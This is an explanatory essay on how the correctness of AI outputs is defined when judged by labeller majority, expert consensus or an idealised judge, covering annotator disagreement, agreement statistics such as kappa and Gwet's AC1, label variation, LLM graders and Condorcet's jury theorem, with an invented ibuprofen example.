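# What counts as a correct answer when AI outputs are judged by labeller or expert consensus

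## Three ways to define a correct answer by what judges say

Developers need to decide which of an AI system's outputs are correct in order to measure how good the system is or train a better one. Sometimes a program or an instrument can check an output, but many outputs can't be checked this way, such as whether a summary is fair to a long report or whether a patient can safely follow a chatbot's advice. Developers then ask people, and count an output as correct when those people approve of it. A standard of correctness is the rule that determines which outputs count as correct. Three such standards recur in AI research: the majority view of a group of paid labellers, the agreement of people trained in the subject, and the verdict of an imagined judge with more time and information than any real one. The same output can be correct under one standard and incorrect under another.

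### Outputs that need no judge

A proof checker is the clearest case. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American explained that they sometimes give a fluid infinite speed at a point. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* stressed that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics. Producing and verifying the Lean version took a further 17 hours with the model GPT-6 Astra.

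A proof written in ordinary prose may need expert judges. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness there is "hard to establish without expert review". Whether an output needs judges can therefore depend on its form as well as its subject.

For code, the usual check is a unit test, a small program that runs the code and compares the result with an expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI built from faults in real software projects, uses two sets of these tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, tests that failed because of the fault must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass, to check that the repair has broken nothing else. Other questions have a measurable outcome. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground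 truth' not quite the whole truth?* recounts how Francis Galton reported in 1907 that hundreds of guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 lb, when the ox weighed 1,198 lb.

Automated checks still depend on people to write the tests and state the theorems. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI described an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working code. The company then found flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test it had endorsed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Lean has a milder version of the problem. It can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person has to check that the theorem is the intended one. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time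 Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time any algorithm must take to solve a basic logic problem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked what the Lean statement asserted, not the proof itself, and found that it was the intended result with a weaker bound.

Researchers score outputs against reference values they call "ground truth". The term goes back to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant a measurement taken on the ground rather than one read from an image taken from far above. For the ox's weight, ground truth is a reading from a scale. For code, it is the results that whoever wrote the tests expected. A Lean proof is checked against a statement and the rules of logic, with no stored answer. For the fairness of a summary, ground truth is a record of what some people thought.

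Writers disagree about whether "ground truth" has to be true. The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2022), in their vocabulary of AI terms, define it as the value attached to a labelled item, and add that this need not match the real-world value. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use the term for the true value, which may be unknown or contested. In their usage, expert labels ("gold") and majority labels ("silver") are only stand-ins for ground truth. The ISO/IEC definition is more convenient here because it leaves open whether the reference labels are true. Under that definition, the ground truth of a test with fixed questions is its answer key.

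### Who judges, what they see, how their verdicts combine

| Standard | An output is correct if | Who judges | What they see | How verdicts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller majority | more than half of the labellers call it correct | people paid to judge outputs, without special knowledge of the subject | the question, the output and written instructions | one vote each |
| Expert consensus | informed experts agree that it is correct | people trained in the subject | the same, plus the material needed to check the answer | a vote, discussion, or a ruling by a further reviewer |
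| Idealised judge | an imagined judge would call it correct | nobody real | whatever the definition grants: a full case file, unlimited time, expert help | usually one judge, so nothing to combine |

"Most labellers" sounds simple, but published datasets often depart from it without much notice. Kucharski looked at GoEmotions, for which a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon had people tag 58,000 Reddit comments with 28 categories of emotion. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people tagged it, and no two of them gave the same answer. The team kept any tag that at least two people had chosen, which left only "approval", a tag that three of the five had not picked. The "consensus" was a minority view. Kucharski also found that individual annotators tended to match the consensus labels badly. A language model trained on those labels scored 0.46 on F1,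 a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed tags and wrong ones, and that was enough to beat 87% of the annotators. He doubts that the model understood emotion better than they did. At best, he argues, it had learned the team's counting rule. (Whether a true majority deserves trust depends on how accurate and how independent the voters are, which is the subject of the theory of majority voting.)

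The expert standard requires judges to be "informed", which means having the relevant material as well as the training. If a cardiologist sees only a chatbot's reply, without the patient's drug list or a reference work, her verdict may be little better than a good guess. A developer who reports "expert labels" without saying what material the experts had hasn't shown that the labels meet the standard.

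We can't consult an idealised judge. A definition based on one can be clear and still give no procedure for finding the correct answer, so two people who accept it may disagree about what the judge would conclude. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what such a judge would be like, and AI researchers have tried to approximate one with real people and models.

### Evidence of a correct answer, or what makes it correct

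In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Every standard in the table raises the same question about judges. Their agreement may be evidence of a correct answer that exists independently of them (the evidential reading), or it may be what makes the answer correct (the constitutive reading).

You can quickly tell which reading someone holds by asking whether the judges could all be wrong. On the evidential reading they could, and sometimes they are. For example, every farmer at Galton's fair could have guessed too low. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree while all misunderstanding the concept, or while all following an ambiguous instruction in the same way. They add that a label can be clearly wrong even when nobody knows the right one, as when someone labels a photograph of a tree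 of unknown species "strawberry".

On the constitutive reading, the sentence contradicts itself. LIBOR, the London interbank interest rate, is a rough analogy. Kucharski points out that it was an average of estimates that banks submitted, not a true market rate. If every bank had misjudged the cost of borrowing, LIBOR would still have been the average of their estimates. A clerk could have mistyped a figure or miscalculated the average, but apart from such errors, the panel as a whole could not have been wrong about LIBOR.

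If an answer is correct because an idealised judge would say so, that judge can't be wrong about it, but every real judge can, since no real judge's verdict sets the standard. Much of the standard's appeal is that it ties correctness to judgement without making any actual panel infallible.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the evidential reading into a formula. They borrow it from survey research and psychology, where a measured response is a true value plus an error:

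$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true label. The other terms are errors. $\beta_j$ comes from the item itself, such as a confusing sentence; $\rho_i$ is the annotator's lasting tendency; and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise, such as the effect of tiredness. If the annotators' tendencies point in different directions, averaging over many people shrinks $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_{ijt}$ towards zero, but not $\beta_j$, because everyone who labels the item shares it. The average therefore approaches $\mu_j + \beta_j$, and "the judges were all wrong" is true whenever $\beta_j$ is large enough to change the label. On the constitutive reading, $\beta_j$ is unnecessary because $\mu_j$ is whatever the judges converge on.

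Chew and colleagues also give a version in which the true label may differ between annotators, meant for value-laden tasks such as spotting hate speech. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, 2026), a review of research from 2020 to 2025, goes further. Munir calls it a fallacy to treat annotators as noisy sensors of a single right answer, because real differences of view then appear in the statistics as mistakes. That criticism is fair for judgements of emotion and offence, but much weaker for measurable facts such as the weight of an ox.

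The choice of definition also affects what people do when a model disagrees with an answer key. People usually assume the model is wrong. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a study of how well models check the claims in long research reports, describes a different routine called "audit-then-score". The researchers treat a model's disagreement with the experts as a possible sign that the benchmark is ambiguous or wrong, and use models to scrutinise the labels before scoring anyone. This is sensible if the labels are evidence of the correct answer. If the experts' labels defined the correct answer, an audit could find little besides typing errors and changes of mind.

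### An invented example: ibuprofen and a blood-pressure drug

In a made-up example, a man tells a chatbot that he takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot says this is safe for a few days at the dose on the packet. To check whether the reply is correct, the developer gives judges a form with three boxes: "safe", "safe with precautions" and "not safe".

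Five labellers see the man's question and the chatbot's reply. Four mark the reply "safe", since supermarkets sell ibuprofen and the reply mentions a dose and a time limit. By the majority standard, the chatbot was correct.

Three pharmacists see the same exchange and can consult a reference work on drug interactions. They know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, make drugs like lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys. After some discussion they settle on "safe with precautions", meaning a short course at a low dose if the man is otherwise healthy and monitors his blood pressure. The chatbot mentioned none of this, so its reply was incorrect by the expert standard.

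The idealised judge reads the man's full medical record and takes as long as needed. The record lists a diuretic that he forgot to mention and a recent blood test showing reduced kidney function. Taking ibuprofen with those two drugs is a recognised danger to the kidneys, especially when kidney function is already reduced, so the judge answers "not safe".

If the record instead showed healthy kidneys, no other drugs, and two earlier courses of ibuprofen that went well under a doctor's supervision, the idealised judge might tick "safe" and agree with the labellers rather than the pharmacists. The labellers would then be right, but largely by luck.

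The chatbot had no access to the man's medical record. Marking its reply wrong because of a blood test in that record is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether patients come to harm, but less reasonable if the aim is to compare two models. The developer could instead ask what a judge with unlimited time and medical knowledge would say given only the man's message. That judge would probably want the chatbot to ask what else he takes and whether he has kidney trouble, which none of the three boxes covers.

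Whether the ibuprofen will harm this man's kidneys doesn't depend on what the judges say, so the constitutive reading looks hopeless on that point. But "safe" also involves a view about how small a risk has to be before it is acceptable, which no blood test can measure. Socrates draws a similar distinction earlier in the *Euthyphro*. He says that arithmetic, measuring and weighing quickly settle disputes about number, size and weight, while disputes about right and wrong stay open. A single question to a chatbot, such as whether ibuprofen is safe for this man, can raise both kinds of dispute.

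### Does it matter that people construct every ground truth?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to speak of an independent correct answer at all. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction and never just a record of objective fact. They build on Jaton, whose earlier essay *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology) described ground-truth datasets as "limited and arbitrary". Before any label exists, people have decided where and when to observe, which features to record, what the possible labels are and who applies them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task.

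Högberg and colleagues describe four "construction sites" where this happens:

- Direct measurement of a natural phenomenon. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types and trained a new model, which reached 92%.
- Expert interpretation. A much-used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms draws on a field guide that also had a class for unknown edibility. The dataset's maker put those mushrooms with the poisonous ones, and later users cannot tell them apart.
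- Consensus from a crowd. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the photographs of ImageNet, and an image stayed in if enough of them agreed on it.
- Synthetic data and simulations. Researchers have inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans, to test how well people and models find them.

They reject the idea that an expert works like a neutral sensor, because medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings of the same case. They also argue that collecting more data would not remove the choices behind it. They want developers to build several ground truths for one task, compare the results, and treat any ground truth as reliable only in a particular context. To show how much context can matter, they cite work on MRI scans in which undocumented processing had made a public dataset artificially easy, and performance dropped by 47% on newly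 collected scans.

A constructed label can still be true or false, which is consistent with all of this good advice, and the paper itself contains an example. A survey of Mars counted an impact crater as "fresh" only if the image archive held one picture from before the impact and another from after it. Högberg and colleagues remark that some "genuinely fresh" craters therefore probably ended up as "not fresh". This makes sense only if there is a fact about when the impact happened, which those labels got wrong. Likewise, people chose to sort the mushrooms into two classes and decided where to put the doubtful cases, but they did not choose which mushrooms are poisonous. Once people have framed a question, the answer may no longer depend on them. The set of 14 terrain types and the set of 5 can both be accurate, just as one animal is both a spaniel and a dog, even if one set is more useful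 for planning a landing.

Högberg and colleagues go further at one point. They prefer to speak of "constructing sense" from data, because "making sense" of it assumes an independent ground truth waiting to be discovered. That assumption seems sound for craters and poisons, but less so for the Reddit comment about September. The comment's author may have felt something definite, but the annotators had no way to check, and the label "approval" depends at least as much on a list of 28 words and a two-vote rule as on anything the author felt.

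## Deciding whether a question has one correct answer

A developer who doesn't know whether a question has one correct answer can start by asking several judges and looking at how their answers differ. The judges work independently, and the developer keeps every verdict, not just the most common one. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) tested how many judges this takes by asking crowd workers which medical relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expressed. The spread of answers was about the same with anywhere from about 15 to 50 workers, but different with 10. A developer who can afford only three cardiologists may see that they disagree, but won't learn how cardiologists in general would divide.

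Experts can disagree for several reasons. Suppose two of the pharmacists in the ibuprofen example tick "safe with precautions" and the third ticks "not safe". She may have ticked the wrong box, or she may know about a danger the others have forgotten. She may have taken the question to cover everyone on lisinopril, including people with kidney disease, while her colleagues pictured one healthy man. Or she may think that no avoidable risk to the kidneys is worth taking for a sore back. Correcting the label fixes a slip, a better-informed panel fixes missing knowledge, and clearer wording fixes an unclear question. If the pharmacists differ only in how they weigh the risk, there may be no single correct answer to store.

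### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Show judges the same item again later, and mix in easy items | A judge's answers change, or the easy items come back wrong |
| Missing knowledge | Give every judge the relevant facts | Verdicts converge |
| Ambiguous question | Reword the question, or split it in two | Verdicts converge without any new facts |
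| Different values or interpretations | Ask for reasons | Judges accept the same facts and the same reading, and still differ |

Repeat labels don't catch a careless judge who always ticks the first box, because that judge is perfectly consistent, so the easy items are needed too. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) relied on them heavily in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, because they wanted to measure honest disagreement among crowd workers and so couldn't treat disagreement as a sign of bad work. They first collected examples on which more than 95% of 50 labellers agreed. New workers had to get five of these right, then practised on 10 to 12 more, and after that one item in ten was a hidden test. Workers who scored below 75%, or who made four mistakes in a row, had to stop. On the main task, about 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and the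 later checks removed 14%.

Aroyo and Welty looked for careless workers without using known answers. After setting aside the least clear sentences, they compared each worker with the rest of the crowd and with every other worker individually. Workers who kept disagreeing with the crowd and agreed with hardly anyone else counted as low quality. This method is inexpensive, but a lone expert among laypeople could look like a careless worker.

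Annotators may disagree because some of them lack knowledge that is hard to supply. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using language models as judges, cites a study of data from marginalised communities in which annotators who were familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not. A glossary might resolve the disagreement. If it doesn't, the cause may still be missing knowledge, because a glossary can't convey everything people learn from living in a neighbourhood for years.

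*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two ways a question can be unclear. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Either problem can look like a difference in knowledge. Aroyo and Welty showed people the sentence "He was the first physician to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy." Medical experts marked it as expressing a causal relation, but crowd workers did not. The experts knew that haemophilia causes the joint disease, but the sentence doesn't state this. In effect, the experts judged whether the relation was true, while the crowd judged whether the sentence expressed it. Rewording the question would probably have removed the disagreement.

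Rewording can also go too far. One set of guidelines from 2002 told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to mark "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as locating her in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, making guidelines ever more precise removes disagreement without improving the labels. Higher agreement after rewording is an improvement only if the new question is still the one the developer wants answered.

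The main way to check whether annotators disagree because their values differ is to look at the reasons they give, but people don't always know or report their real reasons. Annotators' backgrounds can also be informative. Munir reports research in which annotators flagged hate speech significantly more often when it targeted their own racial identity. More facts about the comment are unlikely to close that gap, although part of it may exist because some annotators know what a phrase means to the people it targets.

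Discussion can address several causes of disagreement at once. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a study in which two experts judged whether texts were factually consistent and then discussed every disagreement. Their agreement rose from 0.486 to 0.851, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Discussion therefore resolved most of the original disagreements, though some may have ended because one expert was more persuasive. The second figure measures agreement after discussion, so it isn't comparable with agreement between people who worked separately.

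### Four ways to measure agreement

Agreement statistics summarise how often judges coincide. In this invented case, two reviewers have each judged the same 100 outputs:

| | Reviewer B: correct | Reviewer B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: correct | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Reviewer A: incorrect | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the reviewers gave the same verdict. Here it is (85 + 1)/100, or 86%.

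Two reviewers who say "correct" most of the time will often coincide even if neither reads anything. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.86. The chance agreement $p_e$ is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept their own rate of "correct" but assigned verdicts at random. Both would say "correct" on 0.92 × 0.92 of the items and "incorrect" on 0.08 × 0.08, for a total of 0.8528. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, which is 0.0072 / 0.1472, or about 0.05. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

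Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The reviewers differ on 0.14 of the items. The expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 (184 "correct" and 16 "incorrect") would differ, which is 2 × 184 × 16 / (200 × 199), or about 0.148. Alpha is again about 0.05. Researchers often prefer it to kappa because it can handle any number of judges, missing verdicts, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

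Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that judges guess on only some items, and estimates the share of those items from how evenly the verdicts are split. If $\pi$ is the average share of "correct" verdicts, here 0.92, the estimated share of guessed items for two categories is $4\pi(1-\pi)$, or about 0.29. Two people guessing between two options agree half the time, so chance agreement is half that share, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, or 0.1472. With observed agreement of 0.86, AC1 is (0.86 − 0.1472) / (1 − 0.1472), or about 0.84.

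On a commonly used scale, this agreement therefore counts as "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, even though both are calculated from the same 100 items. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs here because the verdicts are lopsided. If the reviewers had again split on 14 items, 7 each way, but had agreed on 43 "correct" and 43 "incorrect", percent agreement would still be 86%, while kappa, alpha and AC1 would all be about 0.72.

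Kappa is low because knowing reviewer A's verdict barely helps to predict reviewer B's. B says "incorrect" on 8% of all items, and on 1 item in 8, or 12.5%, of those A calls "incorrect". If the developer hired the reviewers to find bad outputs, a low kappa is appropriate, because they rarely flag the same items. But kappa also depends heavily on a handful of items here. If both reviewers had said "incorrect" on two more of the split items, one that only A had flagged and one that only B had, kappa would have been 0.27.

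AC1 suits a developer who wants to know how often a second reviewer would overturn a verdict. Here that is 14% of the time, and the high AC1 reflects it. But AC1 can also rise when a reviewer does no work. If B had marked all 100 outputs "correct" without reading them, agreement with A would have risen to 92% and AC1 to 0.91, while kappa would have fallen to 0. A developer who publishes the four counts doesn't have to choose between these statistics, because readers can calculate any of them from the counts.

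None of the statistics can show that the reviewers were right, because the reviewers may have made the same mistake. The statistics also can't show which of the four causes produced the 14 splits.

### How 45 scientists rated reviews of research papers

A recent study closely resembles the invented table. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels, and if it was at least marginally significant, they said whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms.

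| Question | Criticisms rated twice | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure because of the kappa paradox, and they describe agreement on correctness as almost perfect. That description is too generous, because the two scientists were far from interchangeable when judging which criticisms were bad. They both accepted 743 criticisms, split on about 129, and both rejected 36. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did the same only 36% of the time. If their verdicts were unrelated, that figure would be 11%, so they did share some ability to spot bad criticisms.

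The figure also depends on who wrote the criticism. By the same calculation, the second scientist confirmed an "incorrect" verdict about 54% of the time for criticisms by AI models and 20% for criticisms by people. AC1 hardly differs (0.84 for AI models and 0.81 for people), but kappa is 0.47 for AI models and 0.12 for people. The AI models had to state a main point and support it with quotations, which may have made their errors easier to identify.

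The wording of the form probably caused some of the splits. The scientists had to judge whether the main point was "correct and clearly stated", which is two questions, so two careful readers could easily disagree about a criticism that was right but badly put. They also had to answer "Not Correct" if they had any slight doubt, and they had no training session to agree on what counted as slight.

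The scientists disagreed on significance about 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues call it the most subjective of the three judgements, which is plausible because it depends on what a reader thinks would improve a paper. Kappa is nevertheless slightly higher for significance than for correctness, because the significance ratings were less lopsided. For a benchmark built on these ratings, the raw percentages are more useful than kappa, because they show that a second scientist would be nearly three times as likely to change a stored verdict on significance as one on correctness.

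### A hundred labels per item

Two judges can show that people disagree about an item, but not whether most people agree or opinion is evenly split. Nie and colleagues built the ChaosNLI dataset to measure this. In natural language inference (NLI), a labeller reads a short context and a statement, then decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Two widely used NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, came with five labels per item, and researchers treated the majority label as the right answer. Nie and colleagues took 3,113 items on which only three of the five labellers had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. They also collected 100 new labels for each of 1,532 items from a related task, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations.

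The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. The relabelled items were those that had divided the original labellers most closely, so the changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full sets. In one item, the context describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labellers said this was definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new labellers said "neither". Five people drawn at random from the new group would produce the original result about three times in a thousand. Some results this unlikely are expected by chance among 10,000 items, and this may be one of them, or the original labellers may have approached the task differently.

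More labels settled the headphones example but not another, in which labellers were given a description of a person gliding with a huge parachute and judged the statement that the person "is falling to safety". Fifty labellers called the statement definitely correct and fifty chose "neither". Nie and colleagues had screened out careless workers, and the task requires only everyday knowledge, so the most likely explanation is that the context supports both answers.

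Language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were almost perfectly accurate on items where people agreed and barely better than guessing where people disagreed, a difference that a single accuracy score does not show. A developer who tries to fix the remaining errors may therefore be training a model to predict which way a close vote happened to go.

### Remove the disagreement, or keep all of it?

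*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the now usual name for this phenomenon. The term covers plausible variation between labels, but not errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different answers can't all be right. She writes that some researchers try to resolve the variation by taking a majority vote, fitting a statistical model of the labellers, or discarding items with low agreement. Others, she writes, embrace it and train models on all the labels.

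There is a good case for resolving disagreement among labellers into a single answer. A content filter has to either block a comment or let it through, and a benchmark with one answer per item is easy to score and explain. If a question has one right answer, the minority labels are mistakes, and a standard based on the full distribution of labels preserves them. If 10% of labellers think Milan is the capital of Italy, a model that matched the labels perfectly would give Milan a 10% chance. The distribution also changes with the choice of labellers, so a developer who uses it as the standard also has to justify how they were chosen. Plank accepts that a single answer makes sense where people largely agree, and the capital of Italy is one of her examples.

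Aroyo and Welty take the most extreme opposing position. They write that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. This applies the constitutive reading to almost every question. They propose replacing the single answer with "crowd truth", which records how many workers chose each possible relation for a sentence. Their evidence supports a more modest claim. In one example, a sentence says that patients given gadolinium agents "show signs of" a disease, and annotators split over whether it expresses a cause or a side effect. Most experts couldn't tell from the sentence either. This is a good reason to think the sentence has no single correct label, but it doesn't show that the crowd decides whether gadolinium causes the disease.

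The case for keeping every label is much stronger when the question is about people's reactions. If a comment insults a group that makes up 5% of the labellers, a majority vote mostly records how the other 95% feel about it. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) models disagreement on subjective tasks instead of settling it by majority vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) adds that majority labels may contradict one another. For example, three labellers might agree that harassment means an insult aimed at a person. One sees both an insult and a personal target in a comment, one sees only the insult, and one sees only the target. By majority vote, the comment contains an insult and has a personal target but isn't harassment.

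Keeping the labels can also produce better models. The model in *Dealing with Disagreements* learns from each annotator separately, and it matched or beat ordinary models on seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains on the groups. This takes less computing than training one model per annotator, and it gave better results than either individual models or a majority vote. Plank points out, though, that most papers introducing such methods still score them against a single label per item. A good result then shows that the minority labels help predict the majority label, but not whether the distribution of labels is the right standard.

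The four checks settle much of the dispute for a particular dataset. Labels that come from carelessness or ignorance shouldn't help define the correct answer, however many people share the mistake. Disagreement about an unclear question is a reason to fix the question. Any remaining disagreement is worth keeping, because discarding it would misrepresent what the judges think. Plank concedes that separating errors from real variation is difficult and that researchers have largely overlooked it. She asks them to publish each annotator's labels alongside any combined label, which at least lets others repeat the separation later.

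### Letting judges give more than one answer

Even the full distribution of labels doesn't show whether individual workers were uncertain, because ChaosNLI instructed those who felt uncertain to choose the best category. Fifty labels on each side of the parachute question could therefore come from two confident groups, or from a hundred people who found both answers reasonable and picked one.

A response set removes this uncertainty by letting each judge tick every answer they consider reasonable, instead of being forced to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) stud
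ies what happens when developers choose an automated grader without using response sets. An automated grader is a language model that scores other models' outputs in place of people. Developers usually pick the grader that agrees most often with human labels, and those labels usually come from forced choices.

Forced-choice labels don't show how many people would find each answer reasonable. Suppose 30% of people label a comment "toxic" and 70% label it "not toxic". If none of the 70% would also have accepted "toxic", then 30% of people find that label reasonable. If three in ten of them would have accepted it, the share is 30% plus 21%, or 51%. A filter that blocks whatever at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should let the comment through in the first case and block it in the second, but the forced-choice labels are the same in both. A grader may also rate both answers as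 reasonable, as people do, but pick "toxic" when it has to choose. It then loses marks for disagreeing with people even though its ratings of the two answers match theirs.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, tested five models on toxicity ratings. The final version covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including the relevance, fluency and factual consistency of texts. The researchers put each question to the models in both formats, ten times per item. They had only forced choices from people, so they simulated the missing response sets. They varied the chance that someone who had chosen the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had found in the models. Then they picked the best grader by each of the usual agreement measures and checked how well it decided which outputs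 to filter and estimated how common a property is.

Models chosen as graders for their agreement on forced-choice ratings, where a rater must pick one answer, performed up to 31% worse than models chosen using response sets, where a rater can pick every reasonable answer. The models differed widely in how they handled items with more than one reasonable answer. When they rated the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model that answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. One forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first on this task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error.

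Newer models may have smaller gaps, but the arithmetic of the toxic comment would be the same for them. The simulation is a bigger limitation, because nobody asked the human labellers for their response sets, and Guerdan and colleagues assumed that within a task everyone turns a response set into a single choice in the same way. Their test also assumes a particular purpose for the filter, since it counts a decision to block a comment as right if enough people would find "toxic" a reasonable label. A developer who thinks a filter should follow people's first choice has less reason to worry about forced-choice labels, though the graders would still need to choose as people do.

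The remedies take fairly little work. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option wherever possible, and telling judges when to use it. Where that doesn't work, judges can give response sets. For a dataset that already has forced-choice labels, they collected both kinds of rating for a small sample and used it to estimate how one translates into the other. In their simulations, an estimate from 100 such pairs worked almost as well as knowing the exact translation.

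## Using a majority vote of labellers

When a question does have one correct answer, the cheapest standard is to ask several labellers and keep the answer that most of them give. The mathematical case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied how the reliability of a group's verdict depends on its size. His jury theorem applies to a vote between two options, and it has three conditions:

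- One of the options is right, whatever the voters think.
- Every voter has the same chance of choosing it, and that chance is above one half.
- The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter was wrong tells you nothing about the others.

If all three hold, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number of voters $n$, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

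$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ large enough to be a majority. If five labellers are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, for four it is 36.0%, and for all five it is 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With 25 such labellers, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if each labeller is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%.

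Adding two voters to an existing panel shows why this reversal happens. They can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote and both new voters side with the minority. Given such a split, the chance that they correct a wrong result is $(1-p)p^2$, and the chance that they overturn a correct one is $p(1-p)^2$. The first chance is larger exactly when $p$ is above one half.

### Questions that most people get wrong

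Labellers who do well on average can still be right less than half the time on a particular question, typically because a misconception about it is common. Suppose labellers are right 70% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions in a test, and 40% of the time on the remaining tenth, where a popular belief is false. Their average accuracy is 67%. A majority vote of 25 labellers would be right about 90% of the time, compared with the 96% that Condorcet's formula gives for an accuracy of 67%. Extra labellers would hardly help, because a very large panel would be right on almost all the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all the misconception questions, which again comes to about 90%.

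Adding labellers also concentrates the key's errors in the misconception questions. With five labellers per question, about a third of the wrong answers in this test's key would be on those questions, compared with about 84% with 25 labellers. The larger panel gives a better key overall, but a model that repeats popular mistakes will be marked correct wherever the key contains the same mistakes.

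You can't tell from the number of votes on each side which kind of question you have. In the ibuprofen example, four labellers out of five called the chatbot's reply safe. For simplicity, we can assume that the only possible answers are "safe" and "not safe", and that nothing else favours either. If each labeller had a 70% chance of being right whichever answer was true, a 4–1 vote would make the majority's answer about 93% likely. If the chance was 40%, the same vote would make it about 23% likely, and a unanimous vote would make it even less likely.

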